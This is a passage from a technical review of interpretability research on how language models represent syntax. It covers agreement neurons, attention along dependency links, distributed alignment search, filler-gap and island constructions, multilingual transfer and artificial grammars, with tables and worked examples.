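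This explanation does not cover masked models, in which information about number has to move to the masked verb's position even from the word next to it. But in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) found two patterns in masked models too. They tested multilingual BERT, the left-to-right multilingual model XGLM, and separate BERT-type models for English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They leave open whether the models have two mechanisms or one whose output they use differently depending on the sentence.

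### Shared neurons

If a model uses sentence structure to find the subject, it might use similar neurons for sentences with similar structures. Finlayson and colleagues scored how similar their sentence types were on seven features, including whether the sentence had a relative clause, how many words separated the subject and verb, and the attractor's number. They also counted how many of the most influential neurons each pair of sentence types shared. At layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium, the pattern of shared neurons looked much like the pattern of similarity scores.

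This is fairly weak evidence for a parse. Layer 21 was the best-fitting layer, and the features include distance and number, which a model can register without a parse. In Transformer-XL, sentences with a singular attractor inside a relative clause shared more neurons with prepositional-phrase sentences than with relative-clause sentences whose attractor was plural. In that model, the attractor's number seemed to matter more than the type of phrase.

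As controls, Mueller and colleagues applied the same method to common word pairs, such as "police officer", and to plausible descriptions, such as "red apple". In multilingual BERT and XGLM, the 30 most influential neurons for agreement overlapped considerably between different agreement structures, but had almost no overlap with those for either control. The agreement neurons therefore do more than track which words often occur together.

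In XGLM, one of the two multilingual models, the influential neurons for every structure overlapped significantly between languages, though much less than the neurons for different structures overlapped within one language. In the other model, multilingual BERT, the overlap between languages was rarely significant.

Multilingual BERT also had a total effect close to zero, although patching the best set of neurons for simple agreement produced an effect of about 340. Many other neurons weakly shifted the output towards the wrong form, which cancelled the preference for the correct one. A model can therefore have neurons sensitive to number even when its output shows only a weak preference.

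None of these controls distinguishes a neuron that helps find the subject from one that responds to plurals wherever they occur. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, provide some evidence for the second kind. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they identified, separately for each BLiMP test suite, the 1% of hidden-state coordinates whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

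Three kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of these coordinates with one another: between subjects and verbs, between words like "these" and their nouns, and between words like "themselves" and the nouns they refer to. They shared only 6% to 8% with other areas of grammar. In a phrase like "these cabinets", the noun is right next to the word it agrees with, so there is little need to work out which noun is the right one. Coordinates used for both this kind of agreement and subject-verb agreement are therefore probably more involved in matching number than in finding a subject.

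Setting the selected coordinates to zero lowered accuracy on the corresponding BLiMP suites by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random coordinates. The drop for selected coordinates varied widely between models, from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model to 20.9 in Gemma-3-4B.

### Does attention follow dependency links?

If a parse guided agreement, it would probably affect which words attention heads attend to. Finlayson and colleagues found little sign of this in GPT-2 Small. Patching heads between singular and plural sentences had no consistent effects. When they zeroed heads instead, one head in layer 0 always mattered, but it always attended to the second word of the prompt. Another head, in layer 2, always attended to the fifth word.

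In "The mother behind the cars", the second word is the subject and the fifth is the attractor, so a model can find the subject by position alone in many of these templates. Africa thinks the heads in the GPT-2 circuit for verb conjugation may also rely on position, by simply attending to the first word. Sharma and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on template sentences with attractors, and blocking its attention from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. The model needed that attention in those three runs, but it could have learned to find the subject by position.

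Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, looked for attention along dependency links in ordinary text. In "He sat on the chair", "chair" depends on "sat" and "on" depends on "chair". An attention head can connect "sat" and "chair", which are one link apart, or directly connect "sat" and "on", which are two links apart. For each head, they counted how often a word attended most strongly to the word at the other end of such a path.

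They then flattened the 10% of heads that best matched each kind of path in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. Flattening leaves a head's attention to the first token unchanged, because many heads put a lot of weight there by default, and spreads the rest evenly over the other available words. LAMBADA, their second test, requires a model to predict the last word of a passage. These are the losses for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads:

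| Heads flattened | BLiMP accuracy lost | LAMBADA accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for one-link paths | 1.35 points | 4.70 points |
| Top 10% for two-link paths | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

Flattening the same number of random heads caused smaller losses in every case. The other two models gave similar results, except that the gap between targeted and random heads was smaller for Llama on LAMBADA.

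These heads clearly matter, but it is less clear that syntax is the reason. LAMBADA accuracy fell much more than BLiMP accuracy, which suggests that the heads have many other functions. About half of the two-link pairs of this type are also adjacent words, as in "sat on", so a head that always attends to the previous word would score well. When Sashida and colleagues left out adjacent pairs, the best GPT-2 XL head still matched 57% of the rest, down from 71% of all pairs. However, they seem to have included adjacent pairs in the ranking they used to choose which heads to flatten.

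The main experiment also did not target the link between subject and verb. The attention head that best matched this link did so in only about 37% of cases in each of the three models. Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret, because a left-to-right model predicts the verb before the verb can attend to anything. To test how the model selects the subject, an experimenter would have to examine attention from the word before the verb.

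### Preventing syntactic attention during training

Early in training, models use rules much simpler than a parse. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starting points. At first they preferred whichever verb form was more common, such as "is" over "are". Between about steps 128 and 512, the models began to match the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy rose for plural subjects in simple sentences and fell for singular subjects followed by plural attractors. Later, accuracy improved for all sentence types.

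These models therefore do go through a stage of following the nearest-noun rule, in which the verb agrees with the closest noun. It is harder to tell from their behaviour what replaces the rule, because becoming sensitive to longer stretches of text could improve agreement as much as parsing the sentence would.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, intervened in training itself. In ordinary BERT training, some heads suddenly begin to attend to words' syntactic neighbours, and BLiMP scores rise soon afterwards. To test whether the first change is needed for the second, Chen and colleagues trained BERT models with an additional term in the loss:

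$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(i,j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting masked words. The sum runs over pairs of words joined by a dependency link, and $\gamma(i,j)$ adds the largest attention weights between them in each direction, taken over all heads and layers. A positive $\lambda$ discourages such attention, and a negative one encourages it. The results are averages over three training runs:

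| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Discouraged for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Discouraging syntactic attention throughout training made BERT worse at grammar. General damage doesn't fully explain this, because models trained with syntactic attention encouraged were even worse at predicting words but kept their scores on BLiMP, a grammar test. After 300,000 steps, the models with discouraged attention also did almost as well as ordinary ones on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks (0.73 against 0.74). They still scored above chance (0.5) on BLiMP, so they had learned some grammar. Chen and colleagues suggest that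 they relied more on distant context.

This experiment tests what a model can learn without syntactic attention, while an edit to a finished model tests whether its present computation depends on a component. An edited model has no chance to adjust, so it may fail because the edited state is unusual, or because the component has become entangled with others that matter. Chen and colleagues compare such components to a human tailbone. Their models had hundreds of thousands of steps to find another solution, so their remaining failures are better evidence than an edited model's failures that syntactic attention is needed for learning.

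A model may also need a component to learn grammar and later stop using it, much as Pythia-1b came to rely on a different attention head. The training experiment therefore cannot show what a finished BERT uses. Chen and colleagues also could not have found the effect by comparing finished models, because the strength of syntactic attention did not correlate with BLiMP scores across 25 separately trained BERT models.

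The penalty is an imperfect test of how a model selects the subject, because it also discourages attention between the subject and its verb, which makes it harder for information about number to pass directly between them. Agreement could therefore suffer even if BERT never used a parse to choose the noun. Dependency links also tend to join words that are close together and related in meaning. A good control would penalise attention between unlinked words that are equally close.

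### Timing across layers

A model that uses a parse to choose the verb must first build the relevant part of that parse. *Derivational Probing* (2025) trained structural probes on BERT's layers to examine when this happens. It compared links inside phrases, such as the subject, with links between the main verb and the words that depend directly on it. For each group, it calculated an average layer, weighted by how much each layer improved the probe's accuracy. If accuracy rose by 0.3 at layer 2 and by 0.1 at layer 6, the average would be (0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.4 = 3.

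In BERT, links inside phrases appeared before the verb's links, while in GPT-2 both appeared at about the same layers. The study then tested BERT on 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", with "avoids" in the ungrammatical version. The verb's links tended to appear earlier in BERT-base's failures than in its successes, but later in BERT-large's failures than in its successes.

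The study proposes that there is a best time to build this structure, and that both models fail when they miss it. But the evidence is correlational, because the experiment did not vary when the structure appeared. BERT-base failed on only 16 pairs and BERT-large on 17, and the effect points in opposite directions in these two closely related models, so it could easily be noise.

The failures may have a cause other than agreement with the wrong noun. The study's example for BERT-base is "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", and its example for BERT-large also has two plural nouns. Agreement with either noun would give a plural verb, so choosing the wrong noun cannot explain these errors. The scores also combine the probabilities of all the words in the sentence, so a word other than the verb could have decided the result.

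## Searching for the causal subspace directly

An edit made through a probe can fail because the probe uses a direction that the model doesn't. Without using a probe, distributed alignment search trains a direction so that swapping the components of two sentences' hidden states along it also swaps the model's predictions.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) found that directions identified by this search control Pythia's predictions far more strongly than probe directions do. But the search could also tie grammatical features to arbitrary words like "dog", and subtracting its success at this removed most or all of the advantage. Later studies used the method to test whether a direction found in one construction or language also works in others. It often does, though its effect is usually weaker than on the sentences used to find it.

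### Swapping one coordinate between two sentences

The method needs pairs of sentences that call for different next words, such as "The keys to the cabinet" (the base, followed by "are") and "The key to the cabinet" (the source, followed by "is"). The experimenter runs the model on both and picks one word and one layer. The edited hidden state is

$$h' = h_b + (a \cdot h_s - a \cdot h_b)\,a$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the hidden states from the base and the source, and $a$ is a unit vector. The edit replaces the base state's component along $a$ with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to $a$ unchanged.

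Suppose $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, the base state is (2, 1) and the source state is (−5, 0). Their values along $a$ are 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and −3. To change the base state's value from 2 to −3, the edit adds −5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−3, −4), which gives (−1, −3). The new state has the same value along $a$ as the source state but differs from it.

Training starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent to make the source's next word as probable as possible after the edit:

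$$\min_a \; -\sum \log p_{h_b \to h'}(y_s \mid b)$$

The sum runs over the training pairs, $y_s$ is the source's next word ("is"), and the model's weights stay fixed. Only the model's output guides this search, whereas a probe learns to tell singular states from plural ones without using that output.

The edit is activation patching restricted to one direction. Its size comes from a real sentence, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a scaling factor like the $\alpha$ in AlterRep.

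### Directions that decode and directions that control

CausalGym has 29 tasks, most of them adapted from an earlier test suite, SyntaxGym. They include subject-verb agreement, displaced phrases, and words like "any" that need a negation or something similar nearby. Both sentences in each pair are grammatical. Arora and colleagues trained directions on 400 examples per task and tested them on 100 others. They also put directions from linear probes and other methods into the same swap formula, and scored each edit by

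$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s \mid b)}{p'(y_b \mid b)}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability before the edit and $p'$ the probability after it. An edit with no effect scores 0. One that turns odds of about 6 to 1 for "are" into 6 to 1 for "is" scores 3.6.

To measure selectivity, they replaced the two target words with "dog" and "give". In the agreement task, singular subjects might be paired with "dog" and plural ones with "give". No grammatical mechanism links these words to number, so an edit that still works shows what the method can force the model to do. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on this control. Both measures use the score at the best word position in each layer, averaged over layers and tasks.

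| Pythia model | Score, trained | Score, probe | Score, difference of averages | Selectivity, trained | Selectivity, probe | Selectivity, difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

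Random directions scored 0.05 or less, so the probe directions have a real effect on the output. In Pythia-1b, the trained direction scored almost three times as high as the probe's, but the definitions imply that at least 7.4 of its 10.74 points also appeared with the arbitrary words. The probe directions were more selective than the trained ones in models with 160 million parameters or more. Their selectivity was even higher than their score, which means that in some places the edit pushed the arbitrary words slightly the wrong way.

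Even so, decoding and control are different. Linear discriminant analysis, another standard way to separate two classes, scored only 0.29 in Pythia-1b. It uses the same labels as the probe but favours directions in which hidden states vary little within each class.

A small example shows why that could matter. Suppose singular and plural states differ by 4 in one coordinate, with a spread of 2 within each group, and by 0.1 in another, with a spread of 0.01. The second coordinate separates the groups much better, by ten spreads instead of two, so the classifier relies on it almost entirely. But a swap along it moves the hidden state by only 0.1, which the rest of the model may barely register. (With 400 examples and thousands of dimensions, the method may also estimate the spreads badly.)

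The scores also show how information travels. In one task, a model reads "who the uncle forged the painting with the help of" and has to leave the position after "of" empty. At step 2,000 of training, the effective positions in Pythia-1b were "who", the first "the" after it, and the last word. After step 10,000, the main verb was also effective. The fully trained model seems to pass the information through more intermediate words, much as BERT does with grammatical number.

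### One direction for several displaced phrases

In "I know what the man built", linguists call the displaced phrase "what" a filler and the empty place after "built" a gap. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions have this structure, and many theories of grammar treat them alike.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* tested whether Pythia treats them alike too. Each pair contrasted a sentence that needs a gap with one that doesn't, such as "I know who the man liked", which can end there, and "I know that the man liked", which needs a word like "him". The study trained directions on six of seven constructions and tested them on the seventh. It also switched between people ("who") and things ("what"). The averages below follow from its regression coefficients for the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

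| Training and test sentences | Edit at the filler | At "the" | At the subject noun | At the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction in training, same type of filler | 4.04 | 3.97 | 2.99 | 11.55 |
| Construction in training, other type of filler | 1.16 | 2.55 | 1.59 | 7.09 |
| New construction, same type of filler | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 10.83 |
| New construction, other type of filler | 0.54 | 1.83 | 0.95 | 6.77 |

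When tested on a construction missing from its training data, a direction kept 94% of its effect at the verb but only about half at the filler. Changing "who" to "what" often reduced the effect more than changing the construction did, although animacy has no role in any standard account of English gaps. Part of this reduction may be unrelated to gaps, because the change also replaces "him" with "it" as the alternative next word in many of these sentences.

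Two controls make it unlikely that the directions simply favour certain outputs. One used subject-verb agreement. The other contrasted "ran", which can end a sentence, with "liked", which needs an object. This second control had the same next words as the gap sentences but no filler. In the single-clause sentences, transfer to both controls was significantly weaker at every position.

Directions found on common constructions tended to work on rare ones, with two exceptions. Directions from relative clauses had little effect on other constructions, although relative clauses were the most common type in a sample of web text (504 in 16,622 sentences). Topicalization, as in "Actually, the boy the man liked", was among the rarest (6 in the sample), but directions from other constructions had little effect on it. The study attributes both exceptions to how much a construction resembles the rest.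 That may be true, but seven constructions are too few to separate the effect of frequency from that of resemblance.

A smaller model gave the opposite result on frequency. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, used a model with the GPT-2 Small architecture, trained on about 100 million words of the kind a child might encounter by age 12. They compared ordinary questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalization, which is almost absent from it.

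| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Directions from the rare construction transferred better than those from the common one. This difference disappeared at later checkpoints, so it may be a temporary effect of training.

All the effects grew during training, from about 0.8 at one million words to about 3 at ten million. Desai and Nair point out that children show sensitivity to gaps at around 18 months, well before they have heard ten million words, and they conclude that human learners need built-in biases specific to language. The comparison with children is loose, since the model learned from text alone. But the search's flexibility alone cannot explain the later scores, because the search was equally flexible at one million words and achieved almost nothing there.

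### The same question without a trained direction

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, doubted that the trained directions would work on new vocabulary. They built new versions of the seven gap constructions from a vocabulary of 4,275 words, including a second test set that shared no words or sentence templates with the training data. Directions that worked on familiar vocabulary failed to generalise to this second set. Ordinary activation patching, which requires no training, gave consistent results on both.

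The patching results nevertheless support a shared mechanism. In Pythia-1b, the same few attention heads, mainly heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9, carried information to the last word in all seven constructions. The pattern was different in a control task about capital cities. The constructions also shared heads in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and in two Gemma 3 models.

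The results were different for words like "any" and "ever", which can follow "no", "if", "only" and several other triggers. According to one theory, a single logical property accounts for all these contexts. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight of them and found that the important heads and MLPs varied from one context to another. So the method doesn't always find shared components where linguists propose a common category.

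Kumon and Yanaka also multiplied the output of the three heads by factors between 0.8 and 1.5. Larger factors generally improved or maintained Pythia-1b's accuracy on BLiMP's gap sentences, including types that the original search had not covered. Accuracy also rose on subject-verb agreement, but only where another noun came between the subject and the verb.

None of these three heads is the layer 13 head that carries most of the number information in Pythia-1b. They might help select the right noun before that head copies its number, which would be the missing structural step in the agreement circuit. Nobody seems to have tested this. A test would disable the three heads and check which noun's number the layer 13 head then carries.

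Kryvosheieva and colleagues found much less sharing among gap constructions when they compared individual coordinates. The 1% of coordinates most sensitive to one gap construction overlapped by 13% on average with those for another, compared with 5% for other areas of grammar. Different types of agreement between words like "these" and their nouns overlapped by 69%. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks because, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues mention, a direction can combine thousands of coordinates, so two constructions could share a direction without sharing their most sensitive coordinates.

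### Sentences that block a gap

The gap after "saw" is fine in "I know what she looked down and saw", but most speakers find the gap after "loves" odd in "I know what she hates art and loves". Linguists call structures that block a gap "islands". How strongly sentences like these block a gap depends on their words, so they are a good test of whether a model applies a general rule or judges each phrase separately.

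In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) took human ratings for 33 such verb phrases. For each phrase, they measured how much "what", compared with "that", shifted a model's predictions toward a gap and away from an object. Across 25 models with up to 9 billion parameters, the correlation between this measure and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

Boguraev and Mahowald then trained directions on simple sentences like "I saw what she got" and swapped activations along those directions in sentences like "I saw what she went back and got". The swaps worked best for phrases in which the model gave a gap high probability. They infer that models use the ordinary gap mechanism in the longer sentences and block it to varying degrees.

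The swap's success in acceptable sentences supports the first half of this claim. Its weak effect in the other sentences gives less support to the second half, because the effect should be weak whether the model blocks the ordinary mechanism or never starts it. A swap copies part of the state from a sentence with "what", and if the full sentence hardly makes the model expect a gap, copying part of its state should not either.

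To test the blocking itself, Boguraev and Mahowald trained a second set of directions to make the model treat a bad phrase, such as "baked cookies and won", like a good one. They trained on six good and six bad phrases and tested on two of each. As a control, they trained another direction with the labels reversed and subtracted its score. The edits worked on the test phrases, and phrases of intermediate acceptability tended to fall between the good and bad ones along these directions.

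In GPT-2, one of these edits worked at the word "and", before the model had read the second verb, with a score 5.03 above the control. To interpret this direction, Boguraev and Mahowald measured where 100,000 fragments of old books fall along it. Phrases that join two steps of one event, like "crept up and stolen", lay near the acceptable end, while lists like "meat and bread" lay near the other. Boguraev and Mahowald suggest that GPT-2 represents two kinds of "and".

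The direction may simply track what type of verb came first, a possibility that Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge they cannot rule out. In "hates art and loves", the first verb already has an object, while in "looked down and saw" it has none. Word vectors that ignore context, averaged over the first verb and its complement, were enough to sort all 16 training and test phrases correctly. The edits show that the information in this direction controls the gap, but not that the model computes an abstract island constraint.

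### The same direction in several languages

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) trained directions in one language and tested them in others. They covered 15 languages, four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, and three phenomena: subject-verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, and gaps. Directions transferred significantly better between languages than to two controls. One control used unrelated next words, and the other tested each direction on the other phenomena. Some transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts.

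Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. In a regression on the transfer scores, the coefficient for grammatical distance was negative at all nine positions tested, ranging from −0.32 to −1.04. The effect of belonging to the same language family was less clear. For gaps, directions worked no better within a family than across all languages, though only seven languages had a full or nearly full set of gap sentences.

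Languages that transferred strongly to others also tended to receive strong transfer. In mGPT, the one model with public training data, the best predictor of transfer was a language's average similarity to the others (correlations of 0.59 to 0.85). The amount of training data correlated with transfer at 0.72 for pronoun gender but only at 0.20 to 0.23 for the other two phenomena. Each correlation is based on only 7 to 13 languages, so the ranking of these predictors could easily change.

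Kryvosheieva and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without training any directions. Across 1,586 pairs of languages in Gemma-3-4B, the overlap between the coordinates most sensitive to subject-verb agreement rose with grammatical similarity (a rank correlation of 0.46). English and Russian agreement shared about 10% of these coordinates, compared with about 2% for English and Chinese. But languages with similar grammar also tend to have shared vocabulary and related words, and neither study can fully separate these factors.

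### Can the swap open a pathway the model does not use?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can produce the right output for the wrong reason. Its simplest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as 0 times the first value plus 2 times the second plus the third. The output always equals $x$, which it gets from the third value. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

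With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which excludes the third value, adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. The swap changes the output because it copies part of the difference in the first value into the second. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

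This could easily happen in MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a hidden state of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect anything later in the model. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in sentences that first mention Mary and John going to a shop and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They swapped information about which name came first. In the table, 100% means that the model's preference for the right name disappears on average, and a higher figure means that the preference reverses.

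| What they swapped in layer 8 | Preference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activity | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A trained direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but swapping a single direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this reduction depended on the part of the direction that later layers cannot read.

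Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these are ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many neurons, not illusions. They also argue that the test of removing the unreadable part rejects good directions. In the small network, the good direction is the third value alone, (0, 0, 1). Removing the unreadable part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

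That calculation seems to be flawed, because the swap formula needs a direction of length one. Rescaled to (0, 0.89, 0.45), the remaining part gives an output of 5, so the good direction passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would help their case, but it does the opposite. They are still right that the test has limits, because it cannot distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in a network with only one output. The remaining part of the misleading direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) points the same way, so that direction also passes after rescaling.

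They also argue that the search failed, rather than producing a misleading success, because the direction flips only 4.2% of predictions in a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several components usually share such a task and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer. Whatever we call the result, the direction still has a much larger effect than the whole MLP that contains it, so its effect is poor evidence about what the MLP normally does.

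This comparison is easy to make for syntax. In Pythia's agreement circuit, the trained number direction had about the same effect as the whole attention head, with no sign of the problem. Most of the gap and language studies edit the full hidden state after a layer, where Makelov and colleagues consider the risk lower. Boguraev and Mahowald also trained directions inside MLPs, and those results most need the extra check.

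### Can a flexible search fit anything?

Sutter and colleagues objected more generally in 2025 that almost any algorithm will fit a model if the alignment between the model's states and the algorithm's variables is flexible enough. If the alignment can be any function, it could in effect look up which sentence a hidden state came from and replace the state with one that leads to the desired output, so we would learn nothing about how the model works from a perfect fit.

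A single linear direction has far less freedom, but in Pythia-1b it still consists of 2,048 adjustable numbers, which CausalGym fitted to 400 examples. CausalGym found some causal effect even in a Pythia-1b model with random weights, which has learned no grammar.

Several controls reduce this worry. Running the search with arbitrary next words shows how large an effect it can produce without grammar, and running it on an untrained model shows how large an effect it can produce without trained weights. Testing a direction on another phenomenon with the same next words, like the "ran" and "liked" sentences, shows whether it merely favours an output. Testing it on new vocabulary and templates shows whether it fits only the training sentences.

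The multilingual study tested its directions most broadly, with unrelated next words, other phenomena, and new grammatical next words for agreement and gaps. The directions mostly passed, but the tests used only sentences built from the same templates. Kumon and Yanaka's directions failed when both the templates and the words changed. For gaps in English, the shared attention heads are therefore better evidence of a common mechanism than any of the trained directions.

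## The same tests in models trained on artificial grammars

Tests on English sentences depend on a guess about which structure a model might build. Researchers can remove much of this guesswork by training a model only on strings generated from a grammar they wrote, because they then know the correct structure of every string.

Few studies have intervened on models trained on artificial grammars. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models the size of GPT-2 on hard artificial grammars and found phrase structure in their hidden states, but they did not edit it in any of their main experiments. Sharma and colleagues intervened on tiny transformers trained to close brackets. Blocking a single attention link destroyed the models' accuracy, but deleting the directions that encoded nesting depth had almost no effect.

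### A grammar with four rules

*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) gives the standard definition of a context-free grammar. It has terminals, which are the symbols in finished strings, and nonterminals, which stand for phrases. One nonterminal is the start symbol. Each rule replaces a single nonterminal with a sequence of symbols, whatever stands around it. In this example, S is the start symbol, and P and Q are two types of phrase:

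- S → P Q
- P → a b
- Q → a Q b
- Q → b a

Applying each rule once gives a string of six symbols:

$$S \Rightarrow P\,Q \Rightarrow a\,b\,Q \Rightarrow a\,b\,a\,Q\,b \Rightarrow a\,b\,a\,b\,a\,b$$

The string looks like "a b" written three times, but the derivation puts one Q inside another:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | a | b | a | b |
| Smallest phrase around it | P | P | outer Q | inner Q | inner Q | outer Q |
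| Phrases that end here | none | P | none | none | inner Q | outer Q, S |
| Depth (phrases around it, with S) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A model trained on such strings is given only the symbols. The other rows are hidden variables, which *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) describes as the internal nodes of a tree whose leaves are visible. A symbol alone does not determine its hidden variables, since one "b" ends P, another starts the inner Q and another ends the outer Q. The hidden variables matter for prediction because the rule Q → a Q b can apply any number of times. After "a b a a b a", for example, a model has to produce exactly two more b's.

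### Why use should be easier to show than in English

When a string is generated from an artificial grammar, its derivation gives the correct tree, so a wrong label can't explain a null result. For English, the tree comes from an annotation scheme, and different schemes can assign different trees to the same sentence.

Artificial grammars also make it easier to separate structure from the properties that usually accompany it. In BERT, erasing dependency labels removed part-of-speech information too. Artificial symbols have no meaning, and the designer can let each one occur about equally often in every role.

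Experimenters can also easily generate thousands of pairs of matched strings, such as "a b b a" and "a b a b a b", which differ only in whether the rule Q → a Q b has applied. They can then patch hidden states between the strings in each pair and work out exactly which continuations should follow. They can also vary the distance between related symbols so that a rule like "use the nearest one" fails.

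But we can know the grammar without knowing which algorithm the model uses. Every string in the example consists of "a b", some number of a's, "b a", and the same number of b's. A model could get all of them right by counting, without representing phrases.

### Phrase structure in models the size of GPT-2

The hardest grammar in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments has seven levels. Each level below the root has three symbols, and each rule rewrites a symbol as two or three symbols from the next level down. Only the three symbols of the lowest level appear in the strings, and about half of the strings are longer than 247 symbols. With so few symbols, a short stretch could belong to several phrases, and which one it belongs to may depend on symbols far away.

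The models were 12-layer transformers with 86 million parameters, trained on 4.9 billion symbols. Given the first 50 symbols of a new string, the better models nearly always completed it grammatically, whereas a random completion would almost never be grammatical.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes on the last layer to predict the phrase around each symbol at each level. The probes could combine hidden states from the whole string, because the first symbols of a phrase are often not enough to identify it. The table gives results for the hardest grammar. Divergence measures how far a model's next-symbol probabilities are from the true ones, so lower is better.

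| Model | Divergence | Probe accuracy, smallest phrases | Probe accuracy, largest phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 design | 0.00455 | 100% | 85.9% |
| Relative positions | 0.00043 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Rotary positions | 0.00060 | 100% | 94.2% |
| Attention set by distance only | 0.00093 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Fixed, uniform attention | 0.00112 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Untrained | | 71.3% | 68.6% |

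A probe could identify a phrase's type from the hidden states of its last symbol and that symbol's immediate neighbours. The models therefore seem to store the type where the phrase ends.

The standard way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, which records the phrases that short stretches of the string could form and combines them into longer phrases. In the four-rule grammar, symbols 1 and 2 form a P and symbols 3 to 6 form a Q, so together they form an S. To identify the S at symbol 6, a model needs the result stored at symbol 2, where P ends. Allen-Zhu and Li found roughly this pattern of attention. After they subtracted the average attention at each distance, symbols at phrase ends attended most to the nearest earlier phrase ends.

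They call all this strong evidence that the models largely mimic dynamic programming. The claims differ a good deal in what supports them:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The models learn the grammar | Generated strings and probabilities |
| The last layer encodes phrase types and phrase ends | Probes, compared with an untrained model |
| Phrase ends attend to nearby phrase ends | Average attention weights |
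| Attention by distance alone gets most of the way | Separately trained models with restricted attention |
| The models work like dynamic programming | Resemblance between the algorithm and the probe and attention results |

Nothing in the table involves editing a trained model's hidden states. The inference that the models use dynamic programming is also the weakest one. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that there are exponentially many ways to carry out the same dynamic program, and that identifying the one a model follows is nearly impossible. Their probes looked only for phrases in the correct tree, which any parsing method would have to find. A dynamic program also records candidate phrases that turn out to be wrong, so finding those in the hidden states would be more specific evidence that a model uses one.

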